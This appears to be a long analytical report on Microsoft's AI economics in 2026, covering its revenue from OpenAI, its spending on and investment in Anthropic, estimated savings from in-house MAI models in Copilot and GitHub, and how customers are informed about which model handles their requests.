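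OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue has since grown. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing the company's quarterly filing, reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11% of the total. Microsoft's total revenue that quarter was $92.3 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), so the widely quoted 11% is right (10.8% before rounding).

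OpenAI's payments that quarter were about two-thirds higher than their average of $6 billion a quarter over the previous year. If OpenAI accounts for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue for the full year to June 2027, accounting rules will require Microsoft to disclose it as a major customer in that year's annual report.

Azure depends on OpenAI more than Microsoft as a whole does. OpenAI's $10 billion would be 30% of Azure's $33.2 billion quarterly revenue if all of it were for Azure. The actual percentage is lower, because the $10 billion presumably includes revenue-sharing payments, as the annual figure did.

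OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is much less certain. Bloomberg estimated the share at about 70% for the year to June. Microsoft hadn't published its AI revenue for the year, so Bloomberg assumed the business had kept growing at the 123% rate reported in March, which gave a total of about $34 billion. If the true total were $40 billion, OpenAI's share would be about 60%.

Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that Microsoft's huge spending on data centres has mainly served one customer. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue of over $214 billion came from customers other than frontier model companies. That only partly answers Zitron's argument, because most of Microsoft's cloud revenue doesn't come from AI, so OpenAI could dominate the AI business and still provide only about a tenth of cloud revenue.

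### The revenue still to come

Microsoft also relied on OpenAI for 45% of its contracted future revenue at the end of December 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI is weighing heavily on Azure*. Contracted future revenue is sales that customers have committed to but that Microsoft hasn't yet recorded.

Microsoft gave no updated percentage in July, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Commercial customers' commitments stood at $678 billion at the end of June 2026, up 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that had come from OpenAI, the other customers' commitments would have grown by 25% to $461 billion:

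OpenAI's minimum share = (678 − 461) ÷ 678 = 32%

The share would be larger if the earlier total included any OpenAI commitments. It had probably fallen below 45% by June, since Hood said all of the latest quarter's growth came from customers other than frontier model companies. A range of about a third to 45% is therefore reasonable.

At its September-quarter rate, OpenAI would take more than six years to spend the $250 billion it has committed, even if all its payments to Microsoft counted towards that total. Microsoft has to build data centres in the meantime, and it expects OpenAI to be able to pay for them.

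Moving Copilot's routine work to MAI models doesn't put this income at risk. OpenAI pays Microsoft for the computing power to train and run OpenAI's own models, and those bills don't depend on which model handles a request in Excel. Microsoft could even rent OpenAI the chips that the move frees up.

The MAI models make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI as a supplier, but not as a customer. If OpenAI ran into serious trouble, Microsoft could send more of Copilot's requests to its own models or to Anthropic's, but it would still have to find other customers for the data centres that OpenAI had promised to use.

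## What Microsoft pays Anthropic for

Microsoft can run OpenAI's models for the cost of the computing, but it has to pay Anthropic when Copilot uses Claude. By October 2026 it was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year, according to The Information, about four times the rate reported in January. In June, Suleyman had said the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost".

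### How Claude got into Copilot

Copilot's customers were complaining by the summer of 2025. Some had hit bugs in experimental features for building PowerPoint decks and editing Excel sheets, and were reluctant to pay more for AI in Office, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. Lamanna, then one of Microsoft's presidents, proposed paying Anthropic for better models. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information, whose account Parekh summarises. Althoff objected to the price, but Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in Excel and PowerPoint.

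Demonstrations alone are weak evidence, because the person arguing for a purchase usually chooses the examples. But Microsoft's product leaders had also found that Claude Sonnet 4 beat OpenAI's models in "subtle but important" ways, such as producing more polished slides. The word "subtle" suggests a small lead, and OpenAI had just released GPT-5, a clear improvement on its earlier models.

Microsoft may also have bought Claude partly to strengthen its bargaining position with OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* suggested. The two companies had spent months in sometimes tense talks over OpenAI's restructuring. Lamanna's case to Nadella, however, was based on quality.

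Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2025. It planned to keep the price at $30 per user per month, so Anthropic's charges would reduce its margin. It also planned to buy access to Claude through Amazon Web Services, its largest cloud computing rival, which hosted Anthropic's models.

### The work Claude does now

Claude's main jobs in Copilot are long or difficult ones, and it shares most of them with OpenAI's models:

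| Product | Claude's job | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mode in the Office programs | Longer tasks in documents, spreadsheets and slides | A growing share of the same work |
| Researcher, which writes reports | Checking an OpenAI model's work, in a feature called Critique | Producing the work that Claude checks |
| Cowork | Tasks with many steps | Preferred model since July |
| GitHub Copilot | Coding, when a developer or the router selects it | Also available |

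Copilot Cowork is the Microsoft product most closely tied to Anthropic. Parekh writes that Microsoft bundled Anthropic's Claude Cowork into a $99 Copilot Cowork tier in 2026. Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June and began charging for use in July, when Nadella said thousands of customers were already paying for their use.

GPT-5.6 replaced Claude as the default in the everyday programs in July. That decision is consistent with Uniyal and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed similarly on both formulas and charts.

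The MAI models can't easily take over the work Microsoft still pays Anthropic for. Microsoft's published comparisons with Claude in GitHub Copilot were mostly against Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, and its claim about Excel covers only the most common tasks. Agent mode and Cowork involve long tasks with many steps, where small models are least proven.

### A bill of $2 billion

The January figure for Microsoft's spending on Anthropic was about $500 million a year. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Spending on Anthropic Approaches $500 Million a Year* put it just below that amount, and Holmes's *Cowork Versus Copilot*, in The Information, put it just above. Both describe the same reporting by The Information, so they don't confirm each other.

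"On track to pay" describes the current pace projected over a year, and Microsoft's actual payments over the past twelve months were probably well below $2 billion. The two figures may also cover different products. The Decoder took the January figure to include both GitHub Copilot and the Office programs. The October figure comes from a story about Office, which describes it only as the cost of powering Copilot. If the October figure excludes GitHub Copilot, spending on the Office programs has more than quadrupled.

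$2 billion spread over 30 million paid seats is $67 per seat a year, or $5.56 a month. That is nearly a fifth of the full $30 price and 31% of the $18 price after a 40% discount. The cost per office seat is lower if the $2 billion includes GitHub Copilot. Customers pay for Cowork by usage, so its share of the spending also brings in separate revenue.

### Can the bill grow while Microsoft cuts back?

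A rising bill is compatible with Suleyman's goal if people are using Copilot more, because the bill depends on three things:

annual bill = conversations per year × share that Claude handles × average cost of a Claude conversation

Some of these can be estimated. Parekh reports that Copilot's corporate users more than doubled between the start of the year and October. Nadella said in July that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, which works out at about 1.7 times over nine months. Together these suggest about 3.4 times as many conversations as in January, while the bill was four times as large. What that implies for Claude's share depends on the cost of each conversation:

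| Average cost of a Claude conversation since January | Claude's share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Up 18% |
| Up by half | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Down 41% |

The cost could have risen or fallen. Agent mode's longer reasoning and Cowork's many steps raise it, but Anthropic's newest small model costs GitHub Copilot customers a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 did. So by October, Microsoft could have been sending Claude a much smaller share of the work or a slightly larger one.

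Microsoft's purchases from Anthropic grew about as fast as Anthropic's sales to everyone else between January and October, so Microsoft doesn't appear to be about to stop buying. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up about 47% on the second. Together, these figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion. Microsoft's January rate of spending equals 2.6% of first-quarter revenue, and its October rate equals 2.9% of third-quarter revenue.

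The figure for Microsoft's June bill from Anthropic is missing. Suleyman stated the goal five months after the first report and four months before the second, so most of the increase could have come before Microsoft tried to reverse it. According to Parekh, Lamanna moved agent-mode work towards OpenAI "in recent months", so the bill may even have peaked over the summer.

If it did, the MAI models probably had little to do with it. If the Excel and Outlook prompts that Bloomberg reported cost about $260,000 a year, they made up one dollar in every 7,700 of the Anthropic bill. That estimate is for early July, and Microsoft could have moved far more work since. But the only shift away from Anthropic that anyone has described in detail is to OpenAI. Lamanna's router, which runs on a language model built at Microsoft, picks the cheapest model that can do the job. This favours both OpenAI's models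 and MAI over Claude.

Reducing the cost is a believable goal, but eliminating it is much less believable. Nadella said in July that Anthropic's models would stay in Microsoft's products, and in October that customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for every task. Microsoft can't keep Anthropic in that competition and pay it nothing. Lamanna's stated ambition is also more modest than eliminating the cost. He tells staff that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI", after the American discount warehouse chain, which means pushing prices down, and Microsoft can do that while still buying from Anthropic.

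"Eliminate" most likely means that Microsoft would stop using Claude for work covered by a fixed-price seat but keep offering it to customers who pay for what they use. Suleyman's "ultimately" doesn't specify a date, whichever meaning is correct.

### What Anthropic pays Microsoft

Anthropic has promised to spend far more with Microsoft than Microsoft spends on Claude. The arrangement began in November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to up to one gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's systems, according to techyes' *Microsoft anthropic partnership claude models azure investment nvidia*. Some of the money returns to Nvidia, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

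Anthropic disclosed its spending commitment to Microsoft in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public. Zinner reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". According to Sean, the commitment runs from November 2026 to June 2033 and averages about $6.7 billion a year. A later amendment added as much as $4.3 billion. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), a Russian report citing The Information, puts the new total at $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion.

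Anthropic's filing also shows that it buys from Microsoft, sells to it and has it as a shareholder, all at once:

| Microsoft's role | Direction of the money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Customer for Claude | Microsoft to Anthropic | Over $2 billion a year, as reported in October |
| Cloud supplier | Anthropic to Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |
| Reseller of Claude on Azure | Azure customers to both | Split not public |
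| Shareholder | Microsoft to Anthropic, as an investment | Up to $5 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic will pay Microsoft more than three dollars for each dollar Microsoft spends on Claude. This compares sales, not profit, because Microsoft has to build or rent the data centres before it can charge for them. Anthropic's business is also much smaller than OpenAI's, which brought in $10 billion in the September quarter alone.

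Anthropic is bound to Microsoft much more tightly than Microsoft is to Anthropic. Anthropic can cancel the agreement only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop any block of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. The right to drop capacity matters because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If that includes Microsoft, it can send less work to Claude next month and still collect Anthropic's full Azure payments.

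Those payments depend on Anthropic staying solvent. It had committed to pay all its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its stock market listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The near-term risk to Microsoft therefore looks small.

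Microsoft is a smaller supplier to Anthropic than Google or Amazon. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon are each more than twice as large as its commitment to Microsoft, and in May Anthropic still described Amazon Web Services as its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

### Selling Claude to other companies

Microsoft also earns money when other businesses buy Claude through Azure. Claude became generally available there in June 2026, running on Nvidia's GB300 chips, with Azure handling billing and access control, according to 杨's *Anthropic商业化加速* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If Microsoft has also moved Copilot's own Claude requests from Amazon to Azure, some of what it pays Anthropic now comes back to it as rent for the chips.

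Months earlier, Microsoft had started counting Claude sales towards its Azure sales staff's quotas, as it does with OpenAI's models. The Decoder calls this unusual for another company's product. It is a strong sign of how much Microsoft wanted Claude sales, because each one earned it less than a sale of OpenAI's models. In January, Microsoft kept 80% of what Azure customers paid for OpenAI's models and a smaller percentage for Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS. The gap has probably widened because Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI in April.

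Sales of Claude through Azure make Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies used the same accounting. When an Azure customer spends a dollar on Claude, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and Microsoft's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI records only its own share of a dollar spent on its models through Azure, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

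### The $3.2 billion gain

Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June 2026, probably because Anthropic's latest private funding round valued the company at $965 billion. The gain is larger than a year of Claude bills at the October rate, but Microsoft pays those bills monthly and hadn't received the gain in cash. Hood reported the gain under "other income", which is outside operating profit, so it didn't improve Copilot's margins.

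More gains may follow. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading in November, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Companies normally have to revalue publicly traded shares every quarter, so Microsoft's reported profit will now rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

The stake gives Microsoft little say in what Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its non-voting shares, and Microsoft may well be one of them. Even if Microsoft's shares carry votes, a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

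A rough calculation shows that owning part of Anthropic gives Microsoft little financial reason to keep buying Claude. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the $965 billion valuation was 20.5 times Anthropic's annual rate of revenue. Suppose Microsoft owned 1% of the company, an assumed figure, and stopped buying $2 billion of Claude a year. If investors cut Anthropic's value by 20.5 times the lost revenue, it would fall by $41 billion and Microsoft's stake by $410 million. Microsoft would lose that once, but it would save $2 billion every year, less the cost of running other models. Its stake would have to be nearly 5% for the loss to match one year's bill.

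Microsoft can want Anthropic to grow while buying less from it, because about 97% of Anthropic's revenue comes from other customers. Their spending supports both the share price and Anthropic's ability to pay for Azure.

The conflict is sharper where Anthropic sells to Microsoft's customers. Claude can now create spreadsheets and slide decks, and Anthropic sells its own Cowork product. tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn’t competing with its own AI partners* calls Microsoft's position awkward because it owns stakes in two labs that are moving into applications and agents.

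The shares are a poor hedge against that competition. If an employer drops a full-price Copilot seat, worth $360 a year, and spends the same amount on Claude, Microsoft's 1% stake would make a one-time gain of about $74, on the same assumptions. Anthropic might also rent more computing capacity from Azure to serve the new customer, but it could just as easily rent it from Amazon or Google.

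## How much the move saves

Microsoft has not published how much it saves by using MAI models in Copilot. Based on public prices and some assumptions, the saving on a large spreadsheet request might be about 13 cents if an MAI model replaces an Anthropic model, and about 4 cents if it replaces an OpenAI model. Both are large savings per request, but the total was probably too small in 2026 to show in Microsoft's accounts.

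### The parts of the cost

The cost of getting a task done depends on how many attempts it takes and what each one costs:

cost of a finished task = attempts × tokens per attempt × (computing cost per token + owner's fee per token)

The computing cost per token depends on the size of the model and the chips that run it. Campus Technology also counts networking, storage and safety systems among the costs. Microsoft pays for much of that whichever model it uses, so a cheaper model can reduce only part of the bill.

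Each of Microsoft's claims concerns a different part of the formula:

| Part of the cost | Claim about MAI models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's fee | None to pay | The same is true of OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself |
| Tokens | 10% lower median in GitHub Copilot | A figure for Excel |
| Computing per token | Only 5 billion active parameters | The size of the models it replaces |
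| Chips | Runs on older H100s and A100s; 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200 | A figure in dollars |
| Attempts | Quality comparable to GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks | A failure rate |

Suleyman wrote in July that Microsoft's new models were "in many cases saving 50-90% of GPU costs". He gave GPU percentages for two uses, pictures in PowerPoint and voices in call centres, but not for the model in Excel and GitHub Copilot.

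Token use and failures have to be considered together, because a model that uses few tokens but often fails isn't cheap. Dividing tokens per task by the success rate gives a rough number of tokens per solved problem, if each retry has the same chance of success. These are the results from the benchmark figures that Microsoft AI published in August:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal Bench 2.1 |
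|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 15,100 | 27,500 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 11,800 | 27,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13,600 | 36,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29,900 | 51,600 |

MAI-Code-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini had the same price per token in June, but Microsoft's model cost 11% more per solved problem on the first test and 24% less on the second.

### Older chips and Maia

Microsoft can run the Excel model on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which date from 2020 and 2022. The main constraint is memory. The model has 137 billion parameters, which take up 137 gigabytes at one byte each and would fit on two 80-gigabyte chips. At half a byte each, they would fit on one. MAI-Thinking-1 has almost a trillion parameters and would need at least a dozen such chips at one byte per parameter.

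Microsoft AI says that using older chips "significantly lowers the cost of deployment". Microsoft already owns many of them, and they are less useful for the largest models. Using them for routine spreadsheet work leaves the newest chips free for jobs that need them. But older chips use more electricity for the same work, so the saving depends on what else Microsoft could do with both kinds of chip.

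The claimed 40% improvement in performance per watt for Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip, means that the same work would take about 29% less electricity. If electricity were 15% of the cost of computing (an assumed figure), the total cost would fall by only about 4%. The improvement matters more at a data centre that has reached the limit of its power supply, because the site could handle 40% more requests with the same power.

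Neither Nadella nor Suleyman said which hardware the 40% was relative to. The savings from Maia and from older chips can't be added together, since each request runs on one or the other. Maia 200 also runs OpenAI's models, so Microsoft would get part of the benefit even without MAI models.

### A worked example

The Indiana Office of Technology estimates that a typical chat uses about 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A spreadsheet task can require running the model several times, so this example uses the same 50,000 input and 5,000 output tokens as the earlier GitHub comparison.

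Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol make a convenient pair because GitHub lists both at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The request therefore costs 15 cents at public prices with either model, ignoring discounts for text the model has already read. The other assumptions are:

- Microsoft pays Anthropic the public price.
- Running GPT-6 Sol costs Microsoft 40% of the public price, or 6 cents.
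- Running the MAI model costs Microsoft 1.6 cents, which is what GitHub charges customers for this request with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The true cost is probably lower, because the price presumably includes some profit.
- When the MAI model fails, it makes two more failed attempts before the other model takes over and succeeds.

| | Replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Replacing GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cost without MAI | 15 cents | 6 cents |
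| Saving if the MAI model never fails | 13.4 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Saving if it fails 10% of the time | 11.6 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Failure rate at which the saving disappears | 74% | 48% |

The savings differ because Microsoft pays Anthropic's full price for Claude, but its licence lets it run GPT-6 Sol for the cost of the computing. A discount from Anthropic would narrow the gap. If Microsoft paid 30% less than the public price, replacing Claude would save 8.9 cents before counting any failures.

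The saving also depends on the size of the request. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 would save only about 1.2 cents on the Indiana Office of Technology's typical chat.

The comparison so far is between a small MAI model and two much larger models, which favors MAI. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, would cost 0.75 cents for the same request at public prices. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash saves Microsoft more than Haiku would only if it costs less than half its list price to run, or if its training in Copilot's harness means it needs fewer tokens or attempts. Most of the 13.4-cent saving therefore comes from using a small model, regardless of who made it.

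### When failures cancel the saving

The failure rates in the last row of the table come from this formula:

break-even failure rate = (F − m) ÷ (F + 2m)

F is the cost of using the other model from the start, and m is the cost of one MAI attempt. The numerator is what Microsoft saves when the MAI model succeeds. The denominator is the extra it pays for each failure, which covers two more MAI attempts and then the other model. For Claude, the ratio is 13.4 ÷ 18.2, or 74%.

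A model that failed on almost half of its requests would still save Microsoft money compared with GPT-6 Sol, if someone noticed each failure and the customer didn't mind waiting.

If an employee costs $60 an hour and loses two minutes each time the MAI model fails, each failure costs the customer $2, far more than the computing costs. Counting both Microsoft's and the customer's costs, the saving disappears at a failure rate of 6.1% when the MAI model replaces Claude, and 2.1% when it replaces GPT-6 Sol.

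Those two minutes don't affect Microsoft's finances, at least until the customer decides whether to renew. A router set up to minimise only Microsoft's costs would therefore allow many more failures than customers would want. Errors that nobody notices can do the customer much more harm than the loss of two minutes.

### What a freed chip is worth

The example values computing at Microsoft's cost. But when customers want more computing than Microsoft can supply, that computing is worth what a customer would pay for it.

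If an outside customer pays 15 cents for a GPT-6 Sol request that costs Microsoft 6 cents to run, each cent of computing brings in 2.5 cents of revenue. Replacing GPT-6 Sol with the MAI model in Excel would free 4.4 cents' worth of computing, which Microsoft could sell for 11 cents.

If Claude was running on another company's chips, replacing it saves Microsoft the 15 cents it would have paid Anthropic. But Microsoft now uses its own computing, which costs it 1.6 cents and which it could have sold for 4 cents. The gain is again 11 cents (15 minus 4).

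OpenAI's models are cheap for Microsoft only while it has chips to spare, so the shortage removes their cost advantage over Anthropic's. The calculation assumes that Microsoft can sell all the freed capacity at the same markup, which is less likely for older chips.

Microsoft's results for the September quarter show that it sells freed GPU capacity. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, Hood said that efficiency gains had let Microsoft give more of its capacity to customers of Foundry, where revenue more than tripled in a year. She also attributed that growth to higher revenue per token. She did not say how much of the capacity came from Copilot or from MAI models.

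The shortage looked likely to last some months because some of the chips Microsoft had arranged to rent would not arrive until the first half of 2027. Once supply catches up, a freed chip might sit idle. Microsoft would then save the cost of the electricity but not the chip, so replacing an OpenAI model would save less than 4.4 cents.

### The cost of building the models

Microsoft also has to pay for the people and computing that produce MAI models. The final training run is a small part of that cost, at about $44 million for MAI-Base-2 by the earlier estimate.

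Microsoft doesn't publish a budget for the MAI effort. If it costs $1 billion a year, the MAI models would have to replace about 8.6 billion Claude requests a year to cover that cost, assuming a 10% failure rate. That is between five and six requests a week for each of the 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. If they replaced GPT-6 Sol instead, they would need about 18 a week per seat. These numbers are proportional to the assumed budget.

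Copilot doesn't have to cover the whole cost, because the same division makes image, speech and security models, and Microsoft sells some of its models to other companies. But Microsoft has to keep spending, because it needs new models every few months to stay close to its rivals. It replaced MAI-Code-1-Flash after ten weeks.

The savings and the development costs also appear in different places in Microsoft's accounts. Cheaper requests reduce the cost of goods sold, which improves gross margin. Salaries and computing for research count as operating expenses, which gross margin excludes. The MAI models could therefore improve Copilot's gross margin even if Microsoft were losing money on them overall.

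Microsoft's operating expenses rose 10% in the June quarter and 6% in the September quarter. Hood named research computing and talent as causes both times, but did not say how much went to MAI. If MAI cost $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter, that would be about 1.5% of the operating expenses Microsoft expected for the September quarter, which were at least $16.8 billion.

### Looking for MAI in the margins

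The gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the online versions of Office, hardly moved in the months after the MAI models arrived:

| Quarter | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 65% |
| July to September 2026 | 66% |
| October to December 2026, forecast | About 65% |

Both actual figures were lower than a year earlier. Hood said this was mainly because Azure, which is less profitable, made up a growing share of sales. More efficient products, especially in Azure, offset part of the fall.

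One percent of Microsoft Cloud's $63.9 billion in revenue for the September quarter is $639 million. To save that much by replacing Claude at 11.6 cents a request, the MAI models would have had to take over about 424 million requests a week. Bloomberg's figure for Excel and Outlook in early July was tens of thousands a week. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) said that handling routine work with cheaper in-house models would be "a pretty huge financial advantage", but it could become one only at a volume thousands of times greater than Bloomberg's figure.

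Microsoft's accounts have also become less useful for estimating the saving. In July, Hood could link a slight fall in margin to Copilot because Microsoft reported the division containing Office separately. In September, Microsoft combined Office, Azure and GitHub into one segment, Agents and Infra, which had $76.8 billion in quarterly revenue, so any saving in Excel is now part of a much larger total.

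Copilot's throughput, the amount of work its systems can handle, has improved far more than the margins. In July, Microsoft reported a fourfold rise, and Nadella later announced a further rise of more than 50% in the September quarter. If both figures use the same measure, throughput had grown about sixfold in nine months.

Smaller models would raise throughput, but so would better chips and software. In July, Nadella credited "silicon, systems, and software" for Microsoft's efficiency gains. In October, he also credited data centre design and models. This suggests that model changes had begun to contribute, though he did not say how much or whether the models were MAI's.

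General improvements like these can reduce the saving from MAI. If better software halved the cost of running both GPT-6 Sol and the MAI model, switching to MAI would save 2.2 cents instead of 4.4.

No published figure shows how much the MAI models alone save, because Microsoft changed too many things at once. Microsoft also hasn't said how many requests the MAI models handle or which models they replaced. A saving can appear as lower costs in Copilot or as higher revenue in Azure. A randomised trial like the one proposed for Excel could measure the saving if it also recorded the full cost of finishing each task, including retries.

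### GitHub's new bills

The clearest margin improvement Hood reported came from charging customers differently. When it announced usage-based billing, GitHub (2026) explained that under the old system a quick question and a several-hour coding session could cost a user the same amount. GitHub had been absorbing much of the rising cost of inference and called that system "no longer sustainable".

From June 1, each plan came with a monthly allowance of credits, and customers paid for any usage beyond it. Plan prices stayed the same. The $10 Copilot Pro plan included $10 of credits, and a $19 Business seat included $19. Existing business customers got $30 of credits per seat from June to August to ease the change.

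GitHub Copilot's revenue rose more than 60% from one quarter to the next. By October, customers' use of credits on agentic features had more than doubled since the new billing began.

MAI-Code-1-Flash probably contributed very little to the June quarter's results. It arrived the day after the new billing started, but few individual users had it at launch, and businesses got it only four days before the quarter ended.

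Usage-based billing also changes who benefits from a cheap model. If a developer switches from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for the example request, the charge falls from 15 cents to 1.6 cents. Microsoft no longer pays Anthropic, but it also loses most of the revenue. In Excel, where the customer pays a fixed price per seat, Microsoft keeps the whole saving.

### Whether customers pay less

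In August, GitHub introduced MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to Copilot at a price 73% lower than the original model's. GitHub attributed the cut to more efficient models and better ways of running them, and Microsoft AI said it was passing the savings on. A $10 allowance covers about 625 of the example requests with the new model, compared with about 167 with the original. Customers therefore get more work for the same subscription, but their bills fall only if they were already paying for extra credits.

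Competition may explain the prices better than Microsoft's costs do. MAI-Code-1-Flash launched at the same price as GPT-5.4 mini, and in GitHub's November list MAI-Code-1.1-Flash costs the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. These matches suggest that Microsoft bases its prices on OpenAI's, so the prices are weak evidence of what the models cost to run.

Before June, users who had used up their allowance could often continue with a cheaper model at no extra charge. GitHub ended that option when it changed its billing, at about the same time as Microsoft was introducing a model that would have suited that role.

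In October, Microsoft released a version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that developers can run on their own computers without paying for inference. This moves the cost to the customer, who has to provide a machine with enough memory.

The newest small model, MAI Code 2 Flash, is cheaper per solved problem than GPT-6 Luna only while its half-price offer lasts. 吴 reports that it solved 61.0% of the problems across three benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for Luna. At the discounted price, each solved problem costs about 8.5 cents, including the cost of failed attempts, compared with 14.5 cents for Luna. At full price it would cost 17 cents, 17% more than Luna.

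Companies with narrow, repetitive work may save much more. On Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* product page, a 5G network operator says its customised version of MAI Code 2 Flash is 50 times cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol and performs better on standard network analysis. A developer of automated-driving software reports fixing certain code problems for less than a tenth of the cost of the frontier models it uses. Microsoft chose these examples, and neither company says what the customisation cost.

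Microsoft has not linked any cut in the per-user price of its office subscriptions to its MAI models. Nadella said in October that building capable models cheaply would let Microsoft "transfer those cost benefits to customers", but for Microsoft 365 Copilot he described adding value to the subscription with each new model. So an employer benefits only if Microsoft spends some of the savings on improving Copilot.

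## What customers are told about the model that answers

GitHub Copilot customers can choose an MAI model by name, and a company's administrators can block it. In Excel and Outlook, Microsoft began using MAI models before it told customers. In late November 2026, its help page for Excel still listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers. Using an MAI model can simplify the route a customer's data takes, but Microsoft has published few safety results for these models.

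### What users can see and change

Excel has a model menu in the corner of the Copilot pane. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*, the menu offers Anthropic and OpenAI models and defaults to Auto, which chooses a model for the user. Any other choice lasts only until the session ends. In September, Quickenden (2026) wrote in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* that Microsoft's own models were "coming soon". This presumably meant that they would be added to the menu, because Microsoft AI had announced two months earlier that an MAI model was already live in Excel.

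Excel users can probably avoid MAI by picking a GPT or Claude model at the start of each session, which Office Watch recommends for important or repeated work. For a whole company to avoid MAI this way, every employee would have to remember to do it. Administrators can switch off Anthropic's models for everyone, and in the spring Microsoft announced that administrators would also be able to limit outside suppliers to particular users or groups. Microsoft's published settings include no similar switch for MAI.

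Microsoft told customers that Copilot would show on screen when a Claude model was in use, but an answer without that label could come from either GPT or MAI. By July, many Copilot Chat users could no longer see the names of GPT models, according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*. They chose between settings such as Think Deeper instead, although some could still pick Claude Opus by name.

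| | GitHub Copilot | Excel | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users choose MAI by name? | Yes, on most plans | No | No such option documented |
| Can administrators block MAI? | Yes | No setting documented | No setting documented |
| When did Microsoft announce it? | On launch day, June 2 | July 23, after use had begun | No clear announcement; its July 23 statements conflict |

GitHub also announces when it will withdraw a model. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026) reports that GitHub will withdraw MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on December 18, a month after giving notice. KBY Technologies adds that if a company turned off automatic access to new models so that it could review them first, its developers will lose the old model and get no replacement until somebody enables one.

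### Was Office Watch right?

Office Watch complained in July that the AI in Excel and Outlook might have changed and "Microsoft never told you". The complaint was fair at the time. Suleyman had talked at Build in June about a model tuned for Excel, but a conference speech doesn't notify the people who use the program. Microsoft declined to comment when Bloomberg reported the change on July 7. On July 23 it confirmed that an MAI model was live in Excel, but it gave conflicting accounts of Outlook.

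Microsoft often gives administrators more warning than this through its Message Center. Microsoft (2025) announced on October 20 that GPT-5 would become Copilot's default model and that the rollout would start later that month. Microsoft's *MC1267867* (2026) gave notice of the model menu in PowerPoint. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, administrators also had advance notice that Claude would be on by default in some Office programs from May 4. Microsoft doesn't appear to have posted a similar notice about MAI models in Excel or Outlook.

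The difference may come from how Microsoft discloses its outside suppliers. When it approves another company to handle customer data, it adds that company to a public list, and customers can subscribe to changes. When Microsoft uses an MAI model, it has no new company to add. But GPT-5 also ran on Microsoft's own machines, and Microsoft still announced that change, so it could have announced the change to MAI too.

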